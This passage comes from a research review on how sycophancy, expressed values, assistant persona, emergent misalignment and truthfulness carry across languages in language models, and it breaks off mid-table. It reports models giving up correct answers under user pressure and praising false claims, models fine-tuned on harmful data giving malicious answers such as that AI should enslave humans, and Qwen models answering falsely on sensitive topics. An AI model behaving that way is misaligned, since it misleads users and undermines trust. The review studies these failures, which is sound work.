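(The groups differ from the Common Crawl cut-offs used earlier, which make Hindi medium-resource. Here it counts as low-resource.)

Every model agreed with the user most often in the last group. The increase was no smaller on dangerous topics, where Qwen's gap between the first and last groups was 19.8 points, compared with 18.2 on neutral ones. Gemma 3 and Sarvam-M agreed about as often in the middle group, which consists mostly of Indian languages, as in the first. Sarvam-M was built for Indian languages, so training in a language seems to reduce the gap.

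However, Shah and colleagues did not check whether the models understood the prompts. A model that can't read Lao would choose between the two replies more or less at random, giving a sycophancy rate of about 50%. Most of the rates in the table rise towards that number as the amount of text falls. If Qwen understood only a fifth of the prompts in the last group, was as sycophantic on those as in high-resource languages, and guessed on the rest, its rate would be about 45%, the rate the researchers measured.

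Several models agreed with over 70% of the dangerous prompts in languages such as Khmer and Lao, well above the 50% expected from guessing. This could be sycophancy, but the agreeing replies in the published examples also begin with "Yes" and echo the user's wording, which may lead a model that understands very little to assign them a higher probability.

The researchers blame tokenization because the general-purpose models were more sycophantic in languages whose words the tokenizer splits into many pieces. The researchers call this correlation causal evidence, but languages with heavily split words also tend to have less training text, so it can't show which of the two matters.

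### Yielding or not knowing

Pokharel and Agrawal (2026), in *Disentangling Robustness and Sycophancy in Multilingual LLMs*, tried to separate sycophancy from ignorance. They gave three models 100 questions from TruthfulQA and 100 from Global MMLU in each of six languages, all multiple-choice. After recording the first answers, they applied four kinds of pressure in the language of the question:

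- a flat statement that the answer was incorrect
- a claim that most people disagreed
- a mild expression of doubt
- an emotional appeal to reconsider.

None of these named another answer. The researchers count a change as true sycophancy only if the first answer was right, and as uninformed deference if it was wrong. The table pools their results over both tests and all six languages.

| Model | Right answers changed under pressure | Wrong answers changed under pressure |
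|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 mini | 22% | 66% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 40% | 71% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 57% | 82% |

All three models gave up wrong answers much more readily than right ones. This makes the plain rate of changed answers misleading wherever a model's knowledge differs between languages. If a model answers a share K of the questions correctly, then

share changed = K × (share of right answers changed) + (1 − K) × (share of wrong answers changed).

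If a model changed right and wrong answers at the same rates as GPT-5.4 mini, it would change 31% of its answers in a language where it gets 80% of the questions right. It would change 48% in a language where it gets only 40% right, even though it keeps right answers just as often. Changing a wrong answer can also be an improvement, since about 40–45% of the wrong answers the models changed became right.

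The next table counts only answers that were right at first, and shows how often the models abandoned them.

| Model and test | English | Spanish | French | Russian | Chinese | Japanese |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 mini, TruthfulQA | 26% | 19% | 24% | 16% | 20% | 23% |
| GPT-5.4 mini, Global MMLU | 25% | 14% | 23% | 22% | 27% | 30% |
| Qwen2.5 7B, TruthfulQA | 64% | 30% | 46% | 39% | 22% | 10% |
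| Qwen2.5 7B, Global MMLU | 63% | 40% | 51% | 44% | 32% | 25% |
| Llama 3.1 8B, TruthfulQA | 51% | 46% | 47% | 53% | 48% | 47% |
| Llama 3.1 8B, Global MMLU | 68% | 69% | 61% | 73% | 61% | 51% |

A language effect remains after this control, but it does not favour English. Qwen gave in most often in English, its most accurate language, and least often in Japanese, its least accurate. GPT-5.4 mini resisted pressure about equally well in every language, with retention of 0.94–1.15 relative to English.

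The control is imperfect, because a lucky guess counts as knowing the answer. Llama got 44% of the Japanese questions right on Global MMLU, a four-option test. If it guessed whenever it didn't know, about two-fifths of those right answers were luck, compared with a fifth in English. Luck can't explain why Llama was least sycophantic in Japanese on that test, because a model should surrender lucky answers more easily, which would make it look more sycophantic. But a model with weak Japanese may also fail to understand the objection and repeat its answer, which would make it look less sycophantic than it is.

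Pokharel and Agrawal also report no control in which the user asks again without objecting, so some of the changes may have been random. Their margins of error, typically 4 to 7 points, appear to treat the four kinds of pressure on one question as independent trials, which makes them too narrow. This matters for most of the differences in GPT-5.4 mini, but little for Qwen's 54-point gap between English and Japanese on TruthfulQA.

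A better way to detect lucky guesses is to ask each question many times before applying any pressure. Huang and Zhang asked each of theirs 21 times. A contrary opinion moved a model about 40 points more on dilemmas where its own verdicts were divided than on those where it always gave the same verdict. Even on dilemmas where all 21 verdicts had agreed, Sonnet 5 still moved by 17.5 points. Repeating this procedure in each language would let researchers compare answers that the model holds equally firmly.

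### Agreement in one language only

Researchers can't check whether a model's first answer on a matter of opinion was right. Aldahlawi, Rahman and Ahmad (2026), in *Investigating the Influence of Language on Sycophantic Behavior of Multilingual LLMs*, instead looked for opinions that a model endorses in only one language. They took 353 opinions on abortion, atheism, climate change and feminism from tweets. Each prompt attributed the opinion to a friend of the user and asked whether the model agreed, disagreed or was neutral. GPT-4o translated the prompts from English into five languages and labelled the replies.

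For a set of languages L, let R(ℓ) be the model's stance in language ℓ. A prompt shows language-exclusive sycophancy if, for some language ℓ in L,

R(ℓ) = agree, and R(m) = disagree or neutral for every other language m in L.

The overall rate is the number of such prompts divided by the number of prompts tested. The table shows this rate below the share of opinions each model endorsed in each language. All three models are small and date from 2024.

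| | Claude 3.5 Haiku | GPT-4o mini | Gemini 1.5 Flash |
|---|---|---|---|
| English | 3% | 18% | 11% |
| Arabic | 21% | 45% | 36% |
| Chinese | 8% | 18% | 43% |
| French | 12% | 18% | 43% |
| Portuguese | 6% | 10% | 2% |
| Spanish | 4% | 25% | 35% |
| **Language-exclusive rate** | 10% | 33% | 31% |

Arabic accounted for 80% of Claude's language-exclusive cases and 63% of GPT's, while Chinese accounted for 47% of Gemini's. English accounted for four cases across all three models.

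The overall rate is hard to interpret because it could be high by chance alone. If a model agreed at random with 20% of prompts in each of six languages, it would agree in exactly one language on 39% of them. The concentration of cases in Arabic is better evidence of a language effect, because chance would spread them evenly across languages.

It is less clear that the effect is sycophancy. The opinion belongs to a friend, so endorsing it would do little to flatter the user. A model might also agree with some of the opinions anyway, such as that men and women should have equal rights. Claude agreed with 73 opinions in Arabic and 11 in English, but it also disagreed with 96 in Arabic and 14 in English. It took sides more often in Arabic, which isn't the same as deferring. GPT-4o mini looks more deferential, since it agreed with 160 opinions in Arabic and disagreed with none, compared with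 63 and 39 in English.

A stronger test would present both sides of a dispute and count how often the model endorses each. *ELEPHANT* (2025) does this for personal conflicts and reports that in 48% of cases, models sided with whichever party the user presented. Running that test in Arabic would distinguish deference to the user from a fixed opinion that the model expresses only in Arabic.

### Training against sycophancy in English

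These audits can't show how much of a model's resistance comes from English training. Ranaldi and Pucci (2026) provide more direct evidence in *Learning Multilingual Agentic Policy to Control Sycophancy*, because they tested three open models before and after training them to resist wrong hints. The models learned to choose between asking for clarification, going along with the user and contradicting the user. The training rewarded correct answers and penalised endorsing a wrong belief that the researchers had planted. Ranaldi and Pucci describe this training as English-based.

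The table shows how often the models followed the user's hint before and after training.

| Model | Knowledge, English | Knowledge, multilingual | Maths, English | Maths, multilingual |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | 44% → 12% | 59% → 15% | 56% → 14% | 62% → 16% |
| Qwen3 8B | 41% → 8% | 54% → 12% | 47% → 9% | 55% → 10% |
| Gemma 3 12B | 50% → 9% | 59% → 13% | 55% → 11% | 68% → 16% |

Training removed 73–82% of sycophantic answers in English and 74–82% in the multilingual tests, so nearly all of the benefit carried over. Before training, sycophancy was more common in the multilingual tests, but weaker knowledge could explain that. The researchers selected questions on which hints had swayed a model, so these rates are a poor guide to how often models are sycophantic in ordinary use.

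The multilingual figures are averages, which could hide a weak result in a low-resource language. The researchers reported Swahili separately only in a later experiment, after adding 600 training examples in Italian, Spanish, Chinese and Swahili. Llama's joint rate of sycophancy then fell from 91% to 24% in English and Swahili, and from 78% to 12% in English and Italian. The proportional improvement was therefore somewhat smaller for the pair with Swahili, even with some Swahili training.

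### Does sycophancy follow resource level?

Aziz and colleagues found that models refuse harmful requests much less often in low-resource languages. Among well-resourced languages, sycophancy does not similarly increase as resources decrease. Qwen2.5 was most sycophantic in English, and the three models that judged tweets agreed less in Portuguese than in Chinese or French.

It is still unclear whether resistance to sycophancy carries over to low-resource languages as well as ability does. Shah and colleagues found more agreement in these languages in most models, but a model that understood little would produce similar rates. Pokharel and Agrawal controlled for knowledge but included no low-resource language. Until a study controls for knowledge in low-resource languages, the higher rates are weak evidence that resistance carries over less well than ability.

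### Politeness and facts

Conventions about disagreement differ between languages, so some variation in how models agree may be appropriate. Maraia, Zanzotto and Ranaldi (2026), in *Sounding vs. Being an Expert*, found that deference differed even between regional varieties of Spanish and of Portuguese. They interpret this as a sign that models absorb the social norms of each language.

A prompt's cultural setting can affect sycophancy more than its language does. Sattigeri (2026), in *Extending Beacon to Hindi*, compared English prompts with literal Hindi translations and with Hindi versions adapted to the local culture. Qwen2.5-Coder-7B chose the sycophantic reply for none of the 50 English prompts, one of the literal translations and eight of the adapted versions. In three other models, sycophancy was at least 12 points higher in adapted Hindi than in English, but Sattigeri tested the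 literal translations only on Qwen. Studies that use only translated prompts may therefore miss much of the sycophancy that Hindi speakers encounter.

Tests can also mistake courtesy for sycophancy. In *Receptiveness, Not Sycophancy* (2026), researchers rewrote human replies to show that the writer had listened, and almost all the rewritten replies then scored as validating or more positive on a measure of social sycophancy. A Korean reply that acknowledges the user's view before correcting it could fail such a test even if the correction is accurate.

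But softer wording sometimes accompanies a change in substance. *Cross-Lingual Persona Effects in LLM Negotiation* (2026) reports that Gemini models bargaining with each other reached a deal 24.8 percentage points more often in Korean than in English, and softened their refusals and counter-offers more often too. A second model, Qwen3.7 Flash, showed a smaller and less certain difference of 13.9 points, and its sellers also conceded more in Korean. The researchers do not claim that politeness caused the extra deals, but if it did, a seller relying on the model would have lost money because of it.

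Politeness can justify a gentler correction, but not leaving the user with a false belief. *Pushback in a Haystack* (2026) examines this difference in English, German, Chinese, Hindi and Yoruba. Users presented as students and professors asked seven models for reading on a false statement. The researchers also asked the models directly whether each statement was true, to see whether the models could recognize the error. They labelled individual phrases in the replies as explicit refutation, indirect pushback, praise or confirmation.

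The models pushed back in 65.3% of replies to the requests for reading. In Hindi, Chinese and Yoruba, most of these replies pushed back only indirectly, such as by offering to correct "one small thing". This fits the common view that speakers of these languages communicate less directly. The praise fits local norms less well. Five of the seven models praised the user's statement most in Hindi, although sociolinguists describe compliments as more restrained in South Asia than in the United States.

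The researchers also showed replies to 300 people and found that ambiguous pushback may fail to correct a false belief. A fair test in Hindi or Yoruba would therefore ask native speakers whether the correction was suitably polite and whether they still believed the false statement after reading it.

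## Persona and expressed values across languages

The extra praise that models gave Hindi speakers may be part of a wider difference in persona. Persona is harder to judge across languages than refusal or honesty, because a good adviser might reasonably sound different in Hindi and in Russian, while a model should refuse to give bomb-making instructions in any language.

### Claude in 20 languages

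Anthropic's *Claude’s values across models and languages* (July 2026) sampled 309,815 Claude.ai conversations in which the user had asked for something subjective, such as advice on whether to take a new job. The sample included about 5,000 conversations for each combination of three models (Sonnet 4.6, Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.7) and the 20 most common languages on the site.

Earlier work at the company had produced a list of 3,307 values that Claude expressed. The researchers grouped these by hand into 339 broader values, and a Claude model marked each as present or absent in every conversation. The researchers then looked for values that tended to appear together. For example, warm replies were often encouraging too, and less often rigorous. A statistical method condensed these patterns into four axes, each running between two groups of values.

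| Axis | First group includes | Second group includes | Leaned towards the first | Leaned towards the second |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deference or caution | Accommodation, respect for preferences | Responsible guidance, harm reduction | Arabic | English |
| Warmth or rigour | Encouragement, positive framing | Accuracy, transparency | Hindi, Arabic | English, Russian |
| Depth or brevity | Nuance, critical thinking | Brevity, compliance | English | Arabic |
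| Candour or execution | Honesty, intellectual humility | Optimization, focus on results | Dutch | Indonesian |

The comparison controls for each conversation's task and topic and for the values the user expressed. Otherwise, Claude might look warmer in Hindi only because Hindi speakers asked for more personal advice or wrote more warmly.

Claude's responses varied most across languages in how they balanced warmth against rigour and candour against execution. In Hindi and Arabic, Claude used more polite language and humour, and more often affirmed the user's ideas and work. In English and Russian, it more often challenged assumptions, corrected details and asked for evidence. In Anthropic's example, two people ask for feedback on the same business plan, one in Hindi and one in Russian, and because of these differences come away with different impressions of how good it is.

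For scale, Sonnet 4.6 was 0.17 standard deviations warmer than the overall average, and Opus 4.6 was 0.10 more rigorous. If the scores follow a normal distribution, a randomly chosen Sonnet 4.6 conversation would be warmer than a randomly chosen Opus 4.6 one about 58% of the time. A single user would hardly notice a gap that small, though it could matter across millions of conversations.

### How far to trust the labels

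The four axes capture about 15% of the variation that remains after the controls, according to *Claude responds with more warmth in Hindi and more rigor in Russian*, The Decoder's news report on the study. Most of the variation between conversations therefore lies outside the axes, so two languages could match on all four and still differ in other ways. The 15% is not the share of Claude's values that language explains. The axes do pick out real patterns, because four axes would capture only about 1% if all 339 values varied equally and independently.

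The labelling is a more serious concern. Sonnet 4.6 labelled the conversations, including its own. If it labels ordinary Hindi courtesies as warmth, Claude will seem warmer in Hindi than Hindi speakers would find it. The Decoder reports that the researchers reviewed labels by hand and tested the method on 800 conversations translated into eight languages, but could not rule out some remaining bias. Translated conversations may lack the courtesies a native speaker would use, so the translation test could miss this problem.

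The controls are also limited because nobody sent Claude the same request in 20 languages. People who use Claude in Hindi may differ from people who use it in Russian in age, profession or writing style, and Claude may respond to those differences. Anthropic lists such signals as possible influences, but doesn't know which properties of the training data produced the differences between languages or how much of the variation is desirable.

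### The assistant persona inside Qwen3-32B

Conversations alone can't show whether a model has one character that it expresses differently in each language or several partly separate ones. *The Assistant Persona Differs Across Languages in Activation Space* (Yoo, Rozen and Harris, 2026) investigates this question using the activations of Qwen3-32B, an open model from the Chinese company Alibaba.

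The researchers asked the model 50 questions in each of 31 languages, such as what makes a great leader. The model answered first as itself and then in 30 roles, including a prisoner, a shaman and a journalist. A judge model picked out the replies that stayed fully in role. For each language, they subtracted the average activations for in-role replies from the average for ordinary replies. As with the harmfulness direction, the difference defines a direction, which runs from playing a character towards being the usual assistant.

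They compared each language's direction with the English one using cosine similarity, which is 1 for identical directions and 0 for perpendicular ones. Two random directions in a space with thousands of dimensions would score close to 0.

Similarity to English averaged 0.743, ranging from 0.378 in Swahili to 0.911 in Spanish. It correlated with a language's share of Common Crawl at 0.774. The table also gives results from a second method, which contrasted the assistant with just five roles that are especially unlike it.

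| Languages | Similarity to English | Similarity by the second method | Role-play replies fully in role |
|---|---|---|---|
| 11 high-resource | 0.846 | 0.918 | 82% |
| 10 medium-resource | 0.777 | 0.860 | 68% |
| 9 low-resource | 0.577 | 0.713 | 38% |

The second method showed more similarity between languages, but the order stayed the same. The correlation with Common Crawl share also appeared in two other models, at 0.834 in Gemma 2 27B and 0.482 in Llama 3.3 70B.

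Random noise explains little of the Swahili result. When Yoo and colleagues repeated the whole procedure, the two English directions had a similarity of 0.969 and the two Swahili ones 0.886. If the noise in each run is independent, it should lower the similarity between languages by a factor of about

√(0.969 × 0.886) = 0.93.

A perfect match between English and Swahili would therefore have scored about 0.93. Correcting the measured 0.378 for noise raises it only to about 0.41.

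Repeating a run can't reveal a translation error, however. GPT-5.6 Sol translated all the instructions and questions, and no native speakers checked the translations. Misleading Swahili instructions would have affected both Swahili runs in the same way.

Tokenization is another possible cause, because text in less common languages breaks into more and smaller pieces. When the researchers analysed tokenization and Common Crawl share together, each was independently associated with similarity, about equally strongly. A language's closeness to English in basic vocabulary was not clearly associated with similarity once they controlled for Common Crawl share.

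### A different assistant, or a weaker actor?

Low similarity in Swahili could reflect a weaker ability to role-play, and doesn't necessarily mean that Swahili speakers meet a different assistant. The direction depends as much on how the model plays other characters as on how it behaves normally, and in low-resource languages only 38% of the role-play replies stayed fully in role. If a model can't write convincingly as a shaman in Swahili, its role-play replies will differ less from its normal ones.

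Yoo and colleagues checked this in two ways. First, they recalculated the directions using every reply, whether or not it stayed in role, and the correlation with Common Crawl share was again 0.774. This removes the effect of having fewer usable replies, but it doesn't correct for poorer role-playing. Second, they compared activations from the ordinary replies alone and found that these too resembled the English ones less in languages with less text. This check is weaker than it looks, because those activations also reflect every other difference between, say, Swahili and English text, and the subtraction in the main method removes much of that.

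The researchers also examined which words each direction made the model more likely to produce. In 26 of the 31 languages, the word that best matched the direction was "recommendations" or "policies", and in four more it was "activities", "actions" or "subsidies". In most languages, the opposite end of the direction favoured literary words such as "eternal". Most of the directions point towards giving practical help, so the persona seems to have a common core. The directions may also partly capture a difference in style between practical advice and dramatic prose.

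Chinese was the exception, with a similarity to English of only 0.621 despite being one of the best-resourced languages. Its similarity to the other 29 non-English languages averaged 0.509, while those languages averaged 0.785 among themselves. The model comes from a Chinese company, so a lack of Chinese training text is unlikely to explain this. The assistant was also more distinct from the role-played characters in Chinese than in any other language, so its persona was not faint, unlike in Swahili.

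Yoo and colleagues suggest that the Chinese assistant includes an element of rule-following that the English one lacks. They point to earlier findings that Qwen3 models refuse or answer falsely on politically sensitive subjects in Chinese, although they have learned the facts. One of the words linked to the Chinese direction was "adherence". This is a guess from a few clues, but it can be tested. If the cause is how Alibaba trained Qwen, the Chinese direction should look more ordinary in Gemma and Llama, which American companies made.

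The assistant direction differs noticeably even among some well-resourced languages, whereas the refusal directions discussed earlier are roughly parallel in languages where models refuse reliably. The two findings come from different methods, so their numbers aren't directly comparable. Still, the persona could plausibly vary more than refusal, which is only one of the many habits it combines.

### Personality and opinions trained in English

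Training experiments give more direct evidence of whether a persona carries over. Sun, Baek and Kim (2025), in *Personality Vector*, trained copies of Llama 3.1 8B on English dialogues that showed a high or low level of one personality trait, with 10,000 dialogues for each version. They subtracted the original model's weights from the new ones:

personality change = weights(after training) − weights(before training).

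They then added this change to a model that other developers had adapted to Korean from the same original. The merged weights were

original + 0.6 × (Korean change) + 1.4 × (personality change).

The researchers interviewed the merged model with a Korean version of a standard personality questionnaire, and GPT scored its answers from 1 to 5. They also tested a Chinese model built on Llama. These are the scores for extraversion.

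| Model | Before | After the "high" change | After the "low" change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original, trained directly in English | 2.80 | 4.48 | 1.95 |
| Korean | 3.15 | 4.44 | 3.00 |
| Chinese | 2.25 | 3.75 | 2.13 |

Making the model more extraverted worked well in both Korean and Chinese. The gains were 1.29 points in Korean and 1.50 in Chinese, compared with 1.68 in English, which gives transfer ratios of 0.77 and 0.89. Making it less extraverted hardly worked in either language, with ratios of 0.18 and 0.14. Sun and colleagues conclude that the changes encode underlying traits and not just English wording, but the results for increasing extraversion support this much better than those for decreasing it.

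Even the "high" ratios probably overstate the transfer. The Korean merge used the personality change at 1.4 times its original strength, whereas the English scores come from models at normal strength. The merge also kept only 0.6 of the Korean adaptation, which moved the model back towards the original. The result shows that weight changes from training on English dialogues affect how a model presents itself in Korean, but not how much would carry over from ordinary English training.

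Political opinions provide a cleaner test, because Weeber, Ceron and Padó (2025) trained a model in English and then questioned it in other languages. Their paper, *Do Political Opinions Transfer Between Western Languages?*, used 239 statements from European voting-advice websites in English, German, French, Spanish and Italian. They first tested 15 models and kept the six whose answers were reasonably stable when the wording changed. Those models' answers leaned left overall and differed little between languages, except that they favoured environmental protection more strongly in German, Spanish and Italian than in English.

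Similar answers in five languages could mean that a model has one set of opinions for all of them, or separate sets that happen to agree. To find out, Weeber and colleagues used DPO on statements from English-language party manifestos to train left-wing and right-wing versions of two of the models, Phi-3.5 3B and Llama 3.1 8B. If a model had separate opinions in German, its German answers should not have changed. Instead, opinions shifted by nearly the same amount in all five languages. The clearest exception was the right-wing version of Llama, whose views on the welfare state differed significantly between languages after training.

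This is good evidence that expressed values can carry over from English. But the evidence covers only high-resource Western languages, where transfer should be easiest, and the training taught the models to agree or disagree with short statements, which is a small part of a persona.

### What the spread of bad character adds

Fine-tuning a model on a narrow set of harmful examples can make it behave badly in general, which researchers call emergent misalignment. In the best-known case, GPT-4o learned to write insecure code and then gave malicious answers to unrelated questions, saying for example that AI should enslave humans.

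*Cross-Lingual Emergent Misalignment*, a 2026 conference paper, tests whether such misconduct carries over to other languages. The researchers fine-tuned Tiny Aya, a family of multilingual models with 3.35 billion parameters, on harmful English text and evaluated the models in English, Portuguese, Turkish, Hindi, Marathi, Urdu, Hausa and Yoruba. Misconduct appeared in all eight. It was strongest in the languages whose internal representations overlapped most with what appeared to be a shared direction for misalignment.

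Training on harmful English examples also worsened the model's conduct in Yoruba, which suggests that the two languages rely on some of the same internal parts. If the model had a separate character for each language, the harmful examples would have changed only the English one. Good training in English could then improve conduct in Yoruba in the same way. Bad traits are also easier to attribute to transfer than good ones, because good conduct in a language may come from direct training in it, while developers are unlikely to have taught a model malice in Yoruba.

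Researchers dispute whether what spreads should be called "character". In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, Wang, Dupre la Tour and colleagues (2026), a different team from the one that compared refusal directions, link the bad behaviour to features inside the model that represent personas. On this view, the harmful examples make the model adopt a malicious persona, which then affects everything it writes. *Emergent Misalignment Is Easy, Narrow Misalignment Is Hard* offers a reason why a model would learn something so general. Models can learn to misbehave only on the narrow task, but the general solution was more stable and more efficient. Because that solution isn't tied to one task, it may also carry over to other languages.

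Li, Dai and colleagues (2026) disagree in *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical*. They found that a model gave more malicious answers to questions whose internal representations lay closer to the training data. The correlation between distance and malice averaged −0.73 across 12 combinations of model and dataset. They found no single misalignment direction that worked across different models trained this way, and they argue that the effect is fundamentally different from a change of persona.

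Li and colleagues' account could also explain the Tiny Aya result. If a model represents a Portuguese question much as it represents the English version, the Portuguese question will be about as close to the English training data as the English version is. Misconduct would then spread to Portuguese through shared representations of the subject matter, even without a shared persona. Comparing questions at the same distance from the training data could separate the two explanations. Li and colleagues' account predicts equal malice in English and Yoruba at equal distance, and little malice in either language on distant subjects. If a shared malicious persona were responsible, malice should also appear on distant subjects in both languages.

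Harmful training might also weaken the model's good conduct without giving it a bad character. Good conduct that depends on English training could then fail in every language at once. This would be evidence that the model's restraint is shared across languages, but not that its personality is. Comparison with a control model fine-tuned on the same amount of harmless English text would show how much of the change comes from fine-tuning in general.

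Kim and Kang (2026), cited by Yoo and colleagues, extracted directions for an "evil" persona in several languages and found that they transferred more effectively from high-resource to low-resource languages. This suggests that bad traits spread unevenly across languages.

### Failure to transfer, or adaptation?

When a model's character in one language differs from the intended one, the persona may have failed to transfer because training was less effective in that language, or it may have adapted to suit the people who speak it. Claude's warmth in Hindi could be either. Anthropic suggests that training for consistent values may work better in languages with abundant data, which would mean a failure to transfer in the others. It also suggests that Claude may be following each language's conversational norms, which would be adaptation.

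The models that Weeber and colleagues tested gave similar political answers in five languages, although surveys show that public opinion differs between the countries where people speak those languages. The models' opinions transferred well, but this also meant that they didn't adapt to local opinion. Whether that is good depends on what an assistant is for. Apart from their left-wing lean, the consistent answers would suit a developer who wants neutrality everywhere, but they wouldn't suit a researcher who wants a model to represent German opinion when it writes in German.

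To adapt well, a model has to know the local norms. *Large language models underestimate and partly misrepresent cultural variation in everyday norms* (Eriksson, Vartanova and Strimling, 2026) tested how well GPT-5, GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro know these norms. The models estimated how acceptable people in 90 societies would find 150 everyday scenarios, each combining a behaviour, such as kissing or reading a newspaper, with a situation. The researchers compared the estimates with survey answers from more than 25,000 people.

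The models underestimated the differences between societies, on average by more than half. Their estimates were also a poor guide to which societies were stricter about a given behaviour, and for the average scenario they correlated with the survey at only 0.23–0.33. The estimates were better for kissing and flirting than for ordinary behaviour such as talking.

Those prompts were in English. In a smaller test with 16 societies and 30 scenarios, the researchers used the languages of the original survey. The switch closed 22–69% of the shortfall in the size of the differences, depending on the model, and raised the correlations by 0.04–0.12. But larger differences can still be inaccurate. When Eriksson and colleagues tried every combination of four societies and four languages, the extra variation matched the real differences better in only two of the four models.

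Algeria and Saudi Arabia make a clear comparison because people in both countries answered the same Arabic questionnaire. None of the four models reproduced the difference between the two countries, whether prompted in English or Arabic. A model that becomes warmer in Arabic may therefore be responding to a general idea of Arabic speakers. The experiment tested the models' predictions about norms rather than their own manners, but it makes it unlikely that they adapt their manners to individual countries.

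### Evidence that would tell them apart

The most direct evidence would come from asking speakers of each language what they want from an assistant. Suppose m(L) is the model's position on Anthropic's four axes in language L, and h(L) is the position that speakers of L prefer. The model's shift and the speakers' difference are

s = m(L) − m(English) and d = h(L) − h(English),

and the match between them is

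match = s · d / ( ‖s‖ ‖d‖ ).

A match close to 1 means that the model moved in the direction local users would want, and comparing the lengths of s and d shows whether it moved far enough. On four axes, two unrelated shifts would have a match above 0.5 about one time in five, so the pattern would have to hold across many languages to be good evidence. Nobody has yet published the data on local users' preferences that this test would require, though Anthropic says that deciding how Claude's values should vary would mean weighing the views of people who speak these languages.

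A second clue is whether the differences grow as training text becomes scarcer, which would suggest a failure of transfer, or follow culture, which would suggest adaptation. The internal differences in Qwen3-32B look more like incomplete transfer. The high-resource group was closest to English and included Japanese, Vietnamese and Indonesian as well as German and Spanish, so cultural closeness to English-speaking countries is a poor explanation. Chinese seems to be the main exception, and deliberate training may be the cause.

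Researchers can also change the language and the cultural setting separately. *Made-in China, Thinking in America* (2025) did this by giving Chinese and American models questionnaires about values in Chinese and English. The prompts described the model as a Chinese citizen, described it as an American citizen, or didn't mention nationality. The researchers collected 20 sets of answers for each combination and compared them with those of Chinese and American people. They report that American values persisted in the Chinese models. A similar test of an assistant's persona would tell the model where the user lives. A model that adapts to people should treat an Indian user writing in English somewhat like one writing in Hindi. If its manner changes only with the language, the change is more likely to come from the training text.

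Models differ in how strongly they respond to the language of a prompt. In *On the Credibility of Evaluating LLMs using Survey Questions* (2026), matching the prompt's language to the country often brought a model's answers closer to that country's survey results. The effect was strongest in EuroLLM, a model trained mainly on European data, where the correlation reached 0.37. Qwen's results were more uniform. If models were adapting to the same local norms, they would probably shift in similar ways, so differences this large suggest that much depends on what each developer put into the training data.

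A controlled experiment could show where the differences come from. Researchers could measure the values a model expresses in 20 languages after pretraining alone, train one fixed persona in English, and measure again. Differences that shrank would have come from pretraining, while those that appeared or grew would show that the model adopted the persona more fully in some languages than in others. Researchers could then add examples written by native Hindi speakers, who would decide for themselves how warm the assistant should be, to see whether the model's Hindi manner had been too warm, not warm enough or about right.

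## Comparing alignment and capability in the same model

Studies of refusal and studies of reasoning have mostly tested different models, often in different languages. If refusal carries over worse in one study than maths does in another, the difference may come from the models or languages. A fairer comparison measures refusal and reasoning in the same model, or trains both in the same experiment.

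### Training truthfulness and ability the same way

Dymkiewicz, Vulić and colleagues (2025), in *Donors and Recipients*, came close to this by training nine small assistants on truthfulness and on three abilities with similar numbers of examples. The models came from the Llama 3, Qwen 2.5 and Gemma 3 families and had 0.5 to 8 billion parameters. The researchers used four multiple-choice tests in 11 languages:

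- TruthfulQA, on common misconceptions
- ARC-Challenge, on school science
- HellaSwag, on how an everyday scene is likely to continue
- Global-MMLU-Lite, a short version of the Global MMLU knowledge test.

In each run, the researchers trained a model on one test in one language, such as ARC in French, and then gave it all four tests in all 11 languages. Each run used 300 training examples (215 for Global-MMLU-Lite), with 400 other questions held back for testing. The training adjusted small matrices added to the model and left its original weights unchanged. They repeated every combination three times and averaged the results.

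The table shows how much a model improved on the test it had trained on, but in the other ten languages.

| Trained and tested on | Average gain in other languages | Cases that improved | Cases that fell by at least one point |
|---|---|---|---|
| TruthfulQA | 3.91 points | 96.8% | 0.1% |
| Global-MMLU-Lite | 0.69 points | 58.7% | 21.5% |
| ARC-Challenge | 0.41 points | 66.5% | 2.3% |
| HellaSwag | −0.03 points | 43.7% | 4.5% |

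Truthfulness improved far more than any ability. It accounted for nearly four-fifths of the average gain of 1.25 points, while scores on the three ability tests rose by an average of only 0.36 points, or one or two questions out of 400.

A larger gain in other languages doesn't mean that a larger share of the improvement carried over, because the share also depends on how much the model gained in the language it trained in. Dymkiewicz and colleagues report the transfer ratio only for the four tests together, at about 0.62. TruthfulQA's ratio can be roughly estimated from this figure, which implies an average gain of about 2 points in the training language, or 8 points summed over the four tests. If the ability tests gained as little in the training language as they did elsewhere, TruthfulQA accounted for about 7 of those points, and its ratio was about 0.56. If the ability tests gained 3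 points between them, leaving about 5 for TruthfulQA, its ratio was nearer 0.8.

A side experiment suggests that the ability gains were tiny in every language. On ARC and Global-MMLU-Lite, three of the models gained 0.89 points in the training language and 1.23 in the others. This gives a transfer ratio of 1.4, but it means little with gains this small.

The amount of training also differed by more than the number of examples did. For TruthfulQA, the models learned to predict the full text of each question and its correct answer, while for the other tests they learned to produce only the answer, usually a single letter. This gave them much more text to learn from in the truthfulness runs, which may explain part of the larger gain.

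The ability runs also probably did not teach the models much ability. Training on Global-MMLU-Lite in one language raised the score on that test in another by 0.69 points, but training on any of the other three tests in the language being tested raised it by 2.55–3.09. A few hundred questions about misconceptions could hardly have taught a model law or chemistry. More likely, the models became better at using what they already knew to answer questions in that language.

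Training on the ability tests, at least in such a small amount, did not make the models more truthful in the same language. Their scores on the ability tests improved, but their TruthfulQA scores fell by 0.01 to 0.15 points.

The test language accounted for 75% of the variation in same-test transfer, compared with 9% for the training language and 4% for the model. Training in English produced an average gain of 1.8 points in Spanish, Chinese, Portuguese, Italian, German and French, but only 0.9 in Hindi and Bengali. These averages cover all four tests, but TruthfulQA dominates them, so the gain in truthfulness was probably much smaller in Hindi and Bengali too. The results for every combination are public, so others could check this and calculate a separate transfer ratio for each test.

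### Why TruthfulQA is an imperfect stand-in for alignment

TruthfulQA scores depend partly on knowledge. Another problem is that this experiment took its training and test questions from the same collection, where many correct answers reject a popular belief. A model could raise its score in all 11 languages by learning to prefer that kind of answer, without becoming more honest elsewhere.

The multiple-choice format also leaves out much of what honesty involves. The models chose from ready-made answers instead of writing their own, and nobody pressed them to say something false. The 3.91-point gain is good evidence that a learned way of answering can carry over to other languages, but it is weak evidence that honesty under pressure would, and it isn't direct evidence about refusal.

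### Refusal and ability in Llama and Qwen

Other experiments let us compare refusal and ability in the same model. The table below covers two models. The third column shows the reference score, and the fourth shows the score in the less-resourced language or languages. Every score is a success rate, so higher is better.

| Model | Test | Reference | Less-resourced | Retention | Error multiple |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
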